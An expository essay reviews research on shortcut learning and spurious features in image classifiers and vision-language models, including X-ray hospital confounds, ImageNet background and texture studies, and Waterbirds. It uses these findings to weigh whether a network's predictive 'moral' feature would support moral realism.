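# Shortcut learning, spurious features and the inference from predictive moral features to moral realism

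## Shortcuts, predictive features and the question about moral realism

Shortcut learning is a common failure in machine learning in which a system picks up a cue that tends to accompany the right answer, such as a mark in the corner of an image, and uses it in place of what its designers wanted it to detect. The system does well on ordinary tests, where the cue still accompanies the right answer, but makes mistakes when it doesn't. Most of the known cases involve neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs match the answers people have supplied. The procedure rewards right answers however the network arrives at them.

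Shortcut learning also bears on the question of moral realism. Suppose a network trained on people's moral judgments contains an internal quantity that predicts which acts outside its training data people will call wrong. This might suggest that the quantity tracks something real, and that what it tracks is wrongness. The strength of that inference depends partly on how often such quantities turn out to represent what their names suggest in cases where someone can check.

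### Two cases from X-ray images

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt a well-known network for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays to see whether it would work outside the hospitals that supplied its training images. They had 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient network at Indiana University. The label the network had to predict for each image recorded whether the radiologist's written report pointed to pneumonia. The researchers set aside a fifth of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients as a held-out test set, which comes from the same source as the training data but is never used for training. They used none of the Indiana X-rays in the pneumonia training.

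They scored the network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Oddly, the same network did worse on each hospital's images alone than on the two sets combined, scoring 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on NIH's.

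This happened because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In nearly three quarters of the possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in the mixed test, the sick patient therefore came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by identifying the hospital. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone, and it scored 0.861.

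The researchers trained a second network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Heatmaps of the image areas that influenced its answers highlighted a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. But the network did not need the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand.

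Retellings tend to merge these networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a single model that detected pneumonia by recognising hospitals. But the heatmaps with the metal token come from the hospital detector, and showing that one network can learn to recognise hospitals does not prove that another one did. Zech and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that varied how much recognising the hospital helped to predict pneumonia. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a new network on each set. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every set, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals.

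| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital did not predict the disease, the network performed about equally well at its training hospitals and in Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did at its training hospitals, but its performance in Indiana did not improve. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 patients there had the label, but the performance gap in the imbalanced sets is too large to be explained by the small sample.

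Unlike pneumonia, a patient's diet is something an X-ray should not reveal. In a 2024 study from Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained a small standard image network on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a large osteoarthritis study to predict whether patients avoided refried beans, or whether they avoided beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, which are modest but well above chance. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as writing that the models were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

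Nobody has established which cue the networks used instead to predict beer drinking. A companion paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), reported that a network could identify the clinic behind a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy, and that the clinics differed in their patients' demographics and outcomes. ZME Science adds accuracies of 98.7% for the patient's sex and 92.1% for race, though the same article mistakes the two AUCs for accuracies, so its numbers should be treated with some caution. If eating and drinking habits vary with clinic, sex or race, a network could use those cues to predict them. Removing one such cue did not help much. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a network kept from using one pattern would learn another that it had previously ignored. The researchers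 also warned, in a passage that Health Imaging reproduces, that a network's ability to learn a variable does not show that it uses the variable when trained for something else.

Shortcut learning is still a problem in medical imaging. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, lists hospital markers, patients' age and sex, and visible devices such as pacemakers as established sources of shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML*, from the same year, adds the newer concern that many clinical tools now start from one large pre-trained network, so a shortcut in that network can pass into all of them.

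### What counts as a shortcut

A feature is a quantity that a network computes from its input. It may be the activation of a single unit, which is the number that unit outputs, or a weighted sum of many activations, which researchers call a direction. A feature is predictive when its value helps to predict the label on data the network did not train on. People then name the feature, for example "pneumonia" or "beer drinker". Its named property is the property that the name stands for.

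Features are easy to mislabel. A popular way to find a feature for a concept is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input, and keep the direction that separates examples of the concept from everything else. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that directions found this way often classify very accurately while relying heavily on things that are merely correlated with the concept.

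*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core attributes in photographs as those that are always part of the object, and spurious attributes as those that tend to occur with it without being part of it, as fingers do with a sticking plaster. The distinction extends to other tasks, where a core feature responds to part of what makes the label correct, such as a patch of inflamed lung. A spurious feature predicts the label only because it responds to something else that tends to occur with the label, such as the metal token.

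A shortcut is a rule built on such features. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, and they classify rules by how strict a test they pass. Their example is a small network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The broadest category contains every possible rule, including useless ones like "answer star if there is a white pixel", which fails even on the training pictures because the moons are white too. Some rules fit the training pictures but rely on accidents of those particular pictures, so they fail on new ones of the same kind. At least three rules work on both the training pictures and new ones of the same kind: go by shape, by the number of white pixels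 (the moons are smaller), or by position.

Separating the three rules requires a distribution shift, a change between the training data and the test data. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between shape and position, their network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. The intended rule uses shape and survives the change, but nothing in the training pictures favoured it over the others. Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were in fact smelling the paint.

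Geirhos and colleagues admit that which rule counts as "intended" depends on the observer. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers to find out what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. The word has a settled meaning in statistics, where it describes two things that vary together although neither causes the other. Only 12 of the papers relied on a causal definition. Others called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalize (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or would not be used by a human (53), and some gave more than one reason. Any count of spurious features across studies has to account for these differences in definition.

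Some failures also pass the most popular of these standards, generalization. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the network may still pass a test at a new hospital, but it will miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. Bell and Wang make a similar point with the moon, which affects both the tides and how bright the night is. Brightness therefore predicts the tides quite reliably, but shining a floodlight on the beach would not move the water. They add that no rule can work under every conceivable shift, and that researchers rarely say which shifts they mean.

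A stricter term is therefore useful. A feature tracks a property when it varies because the property varies, and continues to do so when circumstances change. The tube detector tracks tubes but not collapsed lungs, even though it generalizes to many hospitals as a detector of collapsed lungs.

### Three outcomes for a predictive feature

Once a feature has proved predictive, there are three things it might turn out to be:

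- It tracks the named property.
- It tracks another real property, one that tends to accompany the named one.
- It is a processing artifact: a useful pattern that comes from the way the input is processed and is not a property of the thing observed.

The third possibility, a pattern that belongs to nothing outside the network, is different from noise. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critical article on the language people use about AI, points out that networks can pick up chance associations even in datasets made entirely of random numbers. But these associations fail a held-out test, so they never make a feature predictive. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that signal and noise are not the only options. A lens flare in a photograph carries good information about where the light came from and how strong it was, but the camera's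 lens made its row of glowing discs, which were not in the scene.

When the philosopher Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a visual migraine, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of view. He had these migraines nowhere else in the country. The shape perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

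The border between an artifact and a feature that tracks some other property is not sharp. The flickering light that caused the migraine, for example, is real. Buckner offers two tests to help tell them apart. One is to run several quite different methods on the same data, since a pattern that appears under only one of them probably comes from the method. The other is to intervene. For example, a pill that stops the migraine does not move the trees. But he concedes that what counts as an artifact depends partly on the investigator's aims.

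On this scheme the pneumonia network falls mainly under the second outcome. The part of its score that vanished in Indiana came from tracking the hospital, which is as real a property as pneumonia. The second outcome covers only that part, because the network trained on equal rates still scored about 0.74 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.73 in Indiana, so it must have been using something in the images besides the hospital. The knee networks also fall under the second outcome, though it is less certain which property they tracked. Beer drinkers may weigh more, and weight may show in a knee. If the networks were tracking weight, they would still fall under the second outcome.

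### The argument under test

The inference from a predictive moral feature to moral reality can be set out in three steps.

1. A network has a feature that predicts moral matters well: for acts outside its training data, the feature's value goes with whether people label the act wrong.
2. Features that predict well usually track real properties.
3. So there is probably a real moral property that this feature tracks.

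This resembles the no-miracles argument in the philosophy of science, according to which a theory's predictive success would be a miracle unless the theory were roughly accurate.

The conclusion is a form of moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Many realists add that the facts do not depend on anyone's beliefs or attitudes. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls this stronger view robust realism, and it is the view at issue here. Its naturalist form, the subject of the encyclopedia's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), holds that moral facts are natural facts, roughly the kind that scientific methods can discover. Two rival views are also realist. Non-naturalists think moral facts are a kind of their own, and supernaturalists typically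 think they are facts about the divine. The other rivals are anti-realist. Noncognitivists deny that moral claims report facts at all, and the expressivists among them think these claims express attitudes. Error theorists think that moral claims purport to report facts but that none of them succeeds. Relativists and constructivists accept moral truths but think they depend on the standpoint of some person or group.

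The argument suits naturalism best, because tracking is a causal notion and naturalists usually accept that moral facts can cause things. Philosophers have long disputed whether they do. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that our psychological attitudes explain our moral beliefs, which would leave nothing for moral facts to explain. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that Hitler's evil was a natural feature of his character, and that it explains both what he did and why we judge him as we do. A shortcut is the same sort of rival explanation as Harman's, but it explains a network's feature rather than a person's belief.

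The labels give Harman's side some support. A moral feature predicts, in the first instance, what people say about an act. The pneumonia labels were also indirect, since a program extracted them from written reports and, at Mount Sinai, counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. But a doctor who doubts such a label can examine the patient, while someone who doubts a moral label can ask more people or think harder but has no comparable check that both realists and their opponents would accept.

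The argument depends mostly on step two, which can be read in two ways. On the first reading, predictive features usually track some real property. The X-ray cases support that claim, since hospitals and scanners are real. But it shows at most that the moral feature tracks some real property, which might be the wording of the examples or the annotators' disapproval. An error theorist can accept that. To reach a moral property, step two has to mean that predictive features usually track the property they are named for, and the pneumonia network is a counterexample to that claim. The counterexample is not evidence against the argument's conclusion, since pneumonia exists regardless of what the network was tracking.

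A few counterexamples do little to weaken a claim about what usually happens, so it matters how common they are. Counts exist for some networks, but they can include only the failures that somebody has noticed. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), for example, used crowd workers' judgments to label 630 of 5,000 pairings of an image class with a feature as spurious. *Mask of Truth*, which covered parts of medical images to see what networks relied on, found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the performance scores showed no sign of a shortcut, and the paper warns that one can stay hidden in this way.

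The relevant number for step two is the failure rate, the share of predictive features that do not track their named property. It differs from the prior rate, the share of all candidate features, predictive or not, that do track theirs.

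## Backgrounds and co-occurring objects in image classifiers

Researchers have come closest to measuring a failure rate by using photographs of animals and everyday objects, in which almost anyone can tell whether a cue is part of the object or just near it. Attempts to measure the rate began only after several experiments had shown that backgrounds affect image classifiers' predictions.

### Early experiments with backgrounds

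In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger three photographs of cows. For the one taken in an alpine pasture, the tagger listed "cow" first, with a confidence of 0.99. For the two taken by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels, which included "beach" and "water" for both photographs and "mammal" for one.

Three pictures are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues ran a larger test with camera traps, which are cameras triggered by the movement or body heat of passing animals. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. They used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest and trained a network to identify the animals at ten of them. The network got 19.06% wrong on images that the same ten cameras took on other days, and 41.04% wrong on images from nine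 new places in the same region with the same species.

The cameras and lighting differed between places, as well as the backgrounds. When Beery and colleagues cropped each image to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.14% at places seen in training and 19.56% at new places, which is still more than twice as high. Each place also had its own mix of species, so a network that recognised the place could have used it to guess the animal, much as a pneumonia network could use the hospital. The experiment does not show whether this happened.

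In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects from backgrounds more directly. They used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes for training and comparing image classifiers. They grouped some of the classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the object blacked out or covered over, classified about 40% to 50% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 11% by guessing.

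This showed that backgrounds contain useful information, but not that ordinary classifiers use it. To test that, Xiao and colleagues compared classifiers' accuracy on objects pasted onto a background from another photograph of the same class with their accuracy on objects pasted onto a background from a random class. Both sets of images were cut and pasted because the editing can itself disturb a classifier. Classifiers trained on all of ImageNet did 6 to 14 percentage points worse with the random backgrounds, and those trained only on the nine broad classes did 13 to 22 points worse. This comes close to a test of causal reliance, because a model relies causally on a cue when removing only that cue changes its prediction.

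ResNet-50, a widely used network, correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of those with a pasted background of the right class and 76.3% of those with a random background. More than two thirds of the drop in accuracy therefore occurred even when the new background was of the right class. Xiao and colleagues also found that for 87.5% of the objects, some background would make a classifier answer with the background's class. They deliberately searched for the worst backgrounds, so this figure describes the worst case and is weak evidence of how often backgrounds mislead classifiers. The more accurate networks they tested tended both to get more information from backgrounds and to cope better when the backgrounds changed.

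In a third experiment, reported in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) deliberately created a misleading cue by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of water or land. A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in this dataset, called Waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the usual way classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, including those 56, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

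Waterbirds became a standard test for methods that aim to reduce shortcut learning. But researchers created its correlation between bird type and background, so the dataset does not show how often such correlations occur naturally.

### Counting spurious features in ImageNet

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi looked for spurious features in all 1,000 ImageNet classes, extending a study of 232 classes by Singla and Feizi. They called the resulting dataset Salient ImageNet-1M. They proceeded as follows:

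1. They took a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on images altered slightly so as to cause mistakes. The units of such a network tend to respond to things that people can recognise.
2. They examined the 2,048 units in the last layer before the output. For each class, they averaged a unit's activation over the training images that the network assigned to that class, and multiplied the average by the weight that connects the unit to the class's score. The product is the amount that the unit adds to the score on average.
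3. They kept the five units with the highest products for each class, which gave 5,000 pairs of a class and a unit.
4. For each pair, they showed crowd workers the five images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where in the image it responded, and copies of the images altered to activate it even more. They also showed the name and definition of the class and three sample photographs.
5. Five workers judged whether the unit was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. The pair counted as spurious if at least three of them chose a separate object or the background, and as core if most chose the main object.

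Of the 5,000 pairs, 4,370 were core and 630 (12.6%) were spurious. At least one unit was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. Singla and Feizi had picked many of their 232 classes for unusually high or low accuracy, but the share of spurious pairs in those classes was 13.8%, close to the 12.2% in the other 768.

The 12.6% figure is the nearest thing to a failure rate for a large set of predictive features, but a feature can be judged "core" without tracking the class. The workers judged from a few images whether the highlighted area lay on the object. A unit that responds to feathers would pass that test for any class of bird, even though it responds to other birds too. The share of units that fail to track the class they help to predict is therefore probably higher than 12.6%.

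The judgments are also somewhat uncertain. In a follow-up study, workers checked whether each unit picked out the same thing across a larger set of images. They confirmed this for 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. Counting only confirmed pairs lowers the spurious share to 11.5%. But Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues that have no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender or race.

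Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a stricter standard by counting only harmful spurious features, which are enough on their own to make a classifier name the class when the object is absent. In their main example, a bird feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one is visible in another 15%. Classifiers trained on these photographs label pictures of feeders as hummingbirds even when there are no birds in them.

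They studied combinations of units rather than single units. For each class, they multiplied every unit's activation by its weight for that class, then used principal component analysis to find the combinations, called components, along which these products varied most across training photographs. The score for the class equals the sum of the components' contributions plus a constant.

They took the 128 components that varied most in each class. For each one, they altered a plain grey image step by step to raise the component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A researcher then marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions: the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the five training photographs with the highest values for that component all showed that same thing, and the heatmaps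 lay mostly off the object. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and kept 322, or 3.2% of the 10,000 components, in 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that showed a cue without its object. They found 75 for each of 100 components and published them as the Spurious ImageNet dataset. In their examples, several classifiers label graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some photographs of bees on a feeder are classified as hummingbirds, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. These photographs show that a cue can be enough to produce the wrong label, but not how often this happens, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had got wrong.

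They also used the dataset to compare classifiers by their AUC at telling real pictures of the object from pictures of the cue alone. A network called ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained only on the usual 1,000 classes. It scored 0.910 when first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for some of the cues, such as bird feeders. A network is less likely to mistake a cue for the object when it also has to learn a label for the cue.

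The rates of 12.6% and 3.2% differ partly because Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter standard, which excludes any cue that affects the score but cannot trigger the class alone. They found about half as many spurious features and divided by twice as many candidates, which lowers their rate further. The shares of classes affected, 35.7% and 23.3%, are much closer. The two groups also used different networks, and one relied on crowd workers while the other relied on a researcher whose work a second person checked.

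Neuhaus and colleagues think the earlier count missed many spurious features. They note that the five top units for a class often respond to nearly the same training photographs, so a cue that appears in only some of the photographs can go unnoticed. The earlier count included no spurious features for 46 of the 100 classes in their dataset, including hummingbirds. When they applied their own method to the earlier network, keeping five components per class and using the earlier count's looser standard, they found more spurious features than the crowd workers had. This suggests that 12.6% is too low even by that standard.

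Singla and Feizi added noise to either the core or the spurious regions of images, and four standard classifiers lost about as much accuracy in both cases. They concluded that these classifiers do not clearly favour core features. Neuhaus and colleagues object that this result leaves open whether any of the spurious features alone could make a classifier predict a class.

### A unit that responds to mountains

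They also complain that 2,048 units have to serve 1,000 classes, so the same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. One unit in Salient ImageNet-1M seems to respond to mountains. It is core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes, but spurious for the Alpine ibex, the ski and the marmot, which people often photograph in the mountains.

The unit does the same thing in all six cases and only the label changes, so "spurious" describes a relation between a feature and a label. A spurious feature can still respond to something real. Someone who looked only at pictures of ibexes might wrongly call this the ibex unit, but they would be right that it responds to something in the world.

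A spurious feature can be good evidence for its label. In a photograph of a burning match, the flame may be so bright that the matchstick is unrecognisable. The flame is then the best evidence that the photograph contains a matchstick, even though it is not part of the matchstick.

The same point applies to all 630 spurious pairs, because the workers could choose only the main object, a separate object or the background, all of which are things in the photograph. They had no way to report that a unit was responding to a processing artifact. Both groups had also chosen adversarially trained networks because the features of these networks make sense to people. Neuhaus and colleagues note that their generated images would have been meaningless noise with an ordinary network. So these counts cover features that track the wrong real property, and don't measure how common processing artifacts are.

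A moral feature in a network would get its name from the label it helps to predict, as the imagined ibex unit did. If a feature named "wrong" actually responded to bodily injury, it might count as a core feature for a different label, such as "violent".

### Core features that a classifier underuses

A classifier that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual scenes and with the background replaced by plain grey. The table gives the networks' worst-group accuracy.

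| Training images | Usual scenes | Plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background classified the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had learned both cues, but in the usual scenes the background affected its predictions more than the bird did.

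Kirichenko and colleagues therefore tried to repair the network by replacing only its last layer, which weighs the features to produce the answer. They trained the new layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped with the common cases.

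A new last layer is a kind of probe, and probes can rely on features that merely accompany a concept. But the background cannot explain the improvement here, because in the worst group the background points to the wrong answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the limits of the method. They made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network relied on it so completely that its accuracy in the worst group was 0%. A new last layer could still tell coats from dresses, but it did not separate cars from trucks well, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. If the digit did not match the label in even 1% of the training images, however, the network learned the harder feature too.

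The Waterbirds networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so some of their ability to recognize birds may have come from there. In a follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that a network's design and pretraining greatly affect how well it represents core features. Special training methods meant to prevent shortcuts added little by comparison. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained networks were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

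These results complicate the idea of a failure rate, because a classifier that mistakes landbirds over water for waterbirds may still contain features that track the birds quite well. A count of failed classifiers would therefore overstate the number of failed features. However, the classifier's final score is also a feature, and most people looking for "waterbird" in the network would pick it. A predictive feature with the right name may not be the best one the network has.

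Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) found a similar pattern in newer networks. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, they tested 35 models on objects pasted onto backgrounds increasingly unlike the objects' usual surroundings. Every model's accuracy fell as the mismatch grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant backgrounds. When six of the models were shown only the background, they still named the missing object 13.3% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes.

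Bersch and colleagues then examined one of these models, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from them into an answer. In some of its errors, many patches pointed to the right object but the final answer was wrong. A method that went back to the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. But in most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds, few patches pointed to the object at all.

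The steady decline also depends on the measure of distance, which was derived from how image classifiers arrange their classes. Distances based on word meanings or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts gave quite different curves. The classes that classifiers treat as similar may differ from those people would call related.

### Vision-language models

Many newer models learn from both images and text and can answer questions about a picture. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models still depend on what usually surrounds an object. They used GPT-4 to list things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and an object detector to rank real photographs by how clearly each of these things was present. They then asked a model, in three different wordings, whether the object was in the photograph, and compared its answers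 for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs.

On COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of the objects when the cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, recognised 96.9% with the cue and 86.4% without it. The cues also led models to report objects that were not there. In photographs without the object, GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported it 11.2% of the time with the cue and 1.4% without it. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 6.8% and 0.3%. A feeder was again the cue that most often led another model, LLaVA, to report birds that were not there.

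Warning a model in the prompt about the cue did not eliminate the effect. The language part of the system is probably not the only source of the problem, because Hosseini and colleagues found a gap of similar size when they trained simple classifiers directly on the output of an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers.

For each object, Hosseini and colleagues tried many possible cues and reported the one with the largest effect, so the average gaps describe the worst cues they found and cannot serve as failure rates. The photographs with and without a cue may also differ in other ways. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to see than one on a street. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) addresses this second problem with artificial images designed to isolate the effect of objects that usually appear together. The mainstream models it tested were also susceptible to this effect,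 some much more than others.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, searched for spurious cues by starting from a model's mistakes instead of from likely cues. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images wrong. GPT-4o itself then flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly due to a spurious cue, and people agreed in 194 cases. The researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without for each case, and kept the case if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower with the cue. That left 124 cases, or about 1% of the original errors.

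That 1% is a poor estimate of how many errors come from spurious cues, since a case could drop out at any stage because GPT-4o failed to spot the cue. All 15 models scored below chance on the 124 original questions, but these were chosen because GPT-4o had got them wrong, so the newly generated images are a fairer test. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0% on those images, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

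Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated examples of some of the cues. Its accuracy on original questions involving cues it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but it became noticeably worse at ordinary questions. The researchers suggest that these shortcuts account for part of models' normal performance.

Researchers may also make the opposite mistake and blame backgrounds for too many errors. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) studied CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and worked out which parts of an image had most influenced each wrong answer. They found that the background was mainly responsible for only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet, while 46.6% were confusions between similar-looking things, such as two species of ape.

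Yet when Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes into 20 new settings, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points. Some classes were hardly affected, while others lost more than 50 points. The editing itself may have caused part of the drop, as cutting and pasting did for Xiao and colleagues. But even if it didn't, the two findings are compatible. In ordinary photographs the background usually fits the object, so a model that relies on the background will mostly be right, and counting its errors won't reveal that reliance.

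## Texture and shape in image classifiers

A famous claim about image classifiers is that they recognise objects by texture, while people go by shape. Texture, unlike the background of a photograph, is part of the object itself. The claim rests largely on one experiment from 2018, and researchers have recently challenged what that experiment measured.

### The cat with elephant skin

ResNet-50 and many of the other classifiers described so far are convolutional networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over an image and combine the results layer by layer. One network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. This result casts doubt on the view, which many researchers held, that CNNs first detect edges, then assemble them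 into parts such as wheels, and finally into whole objects.

To find out which cue the networks follow, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle.
2. They collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, these typically showed a patch of skin or fur. For manufactured things, they often showed many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles.
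3. They kept only pictures that four standard networks all classified correctly.
4. They merged pairs of pictures using style transfer, a technique that redraws the contents of one image with the surface patterns of another. This gave 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant.

Ten people and the four networks then sorted the images into the 16 categories. The people saw each image for a fraction of a second and were told "There is no right or wrong answer". Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers. ResNet-50 chose the texture in 77.9%, and the other three networks chose it in between 57.1% and 82.8%.

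The researchers then redrew every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for classification. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than the standard network on almost every kind of image distortion they tried, except blurring. Another ResNet-50, trained on both stylized and ordinary images and then on ordinary images alone, was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network (76.7% against 76.1%).

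Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks' reliance on texture came from the ImageNet photographs, not the networks' design. They suggested that the networks may be taking a "shortcut", because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. This became the usual view, and their images became the standard test of whether a network relies on texture or shape.

Some early results already complicated the texture-bias account. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reported that CNNs trained on images with conflicting cues learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture, although every ImageNet-trained network in the study still relied mostly on texture. *Shape or Texture* (2021) found a surprising amount of information about shape at every stage of a CNN. A network that classifies an elephant-textured cat as an elephant may therefore still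 have encoded the cat's shape, much as the Waterbirds networks had learned to recognise the birds.

Geirhos and colleagues also made pictures by filling an object's silhouette with a texture and leaving the background white. The networks preferred texture less strongly in these pictures, which the researchers considered harder to interpret.

### Preference and reliance

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment measured cue preference when it should have measured cue reliance. A network's cue preference is which cue determines its answer when two cues conflict. Its reliance on a cue is how much worse it does on ordinary images when that cue is removed.

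A network's preference for texture in the conflict test doesn't show how well it can recognise objects by shape. Suppose a network recognises 95% of objects from shape alone and 95% from texture alone, but always follows texture when the two disagree. It would choose texture every time in the conflict test, yet still recognise 95% of the objects in ordinary photographs with the texture removed.

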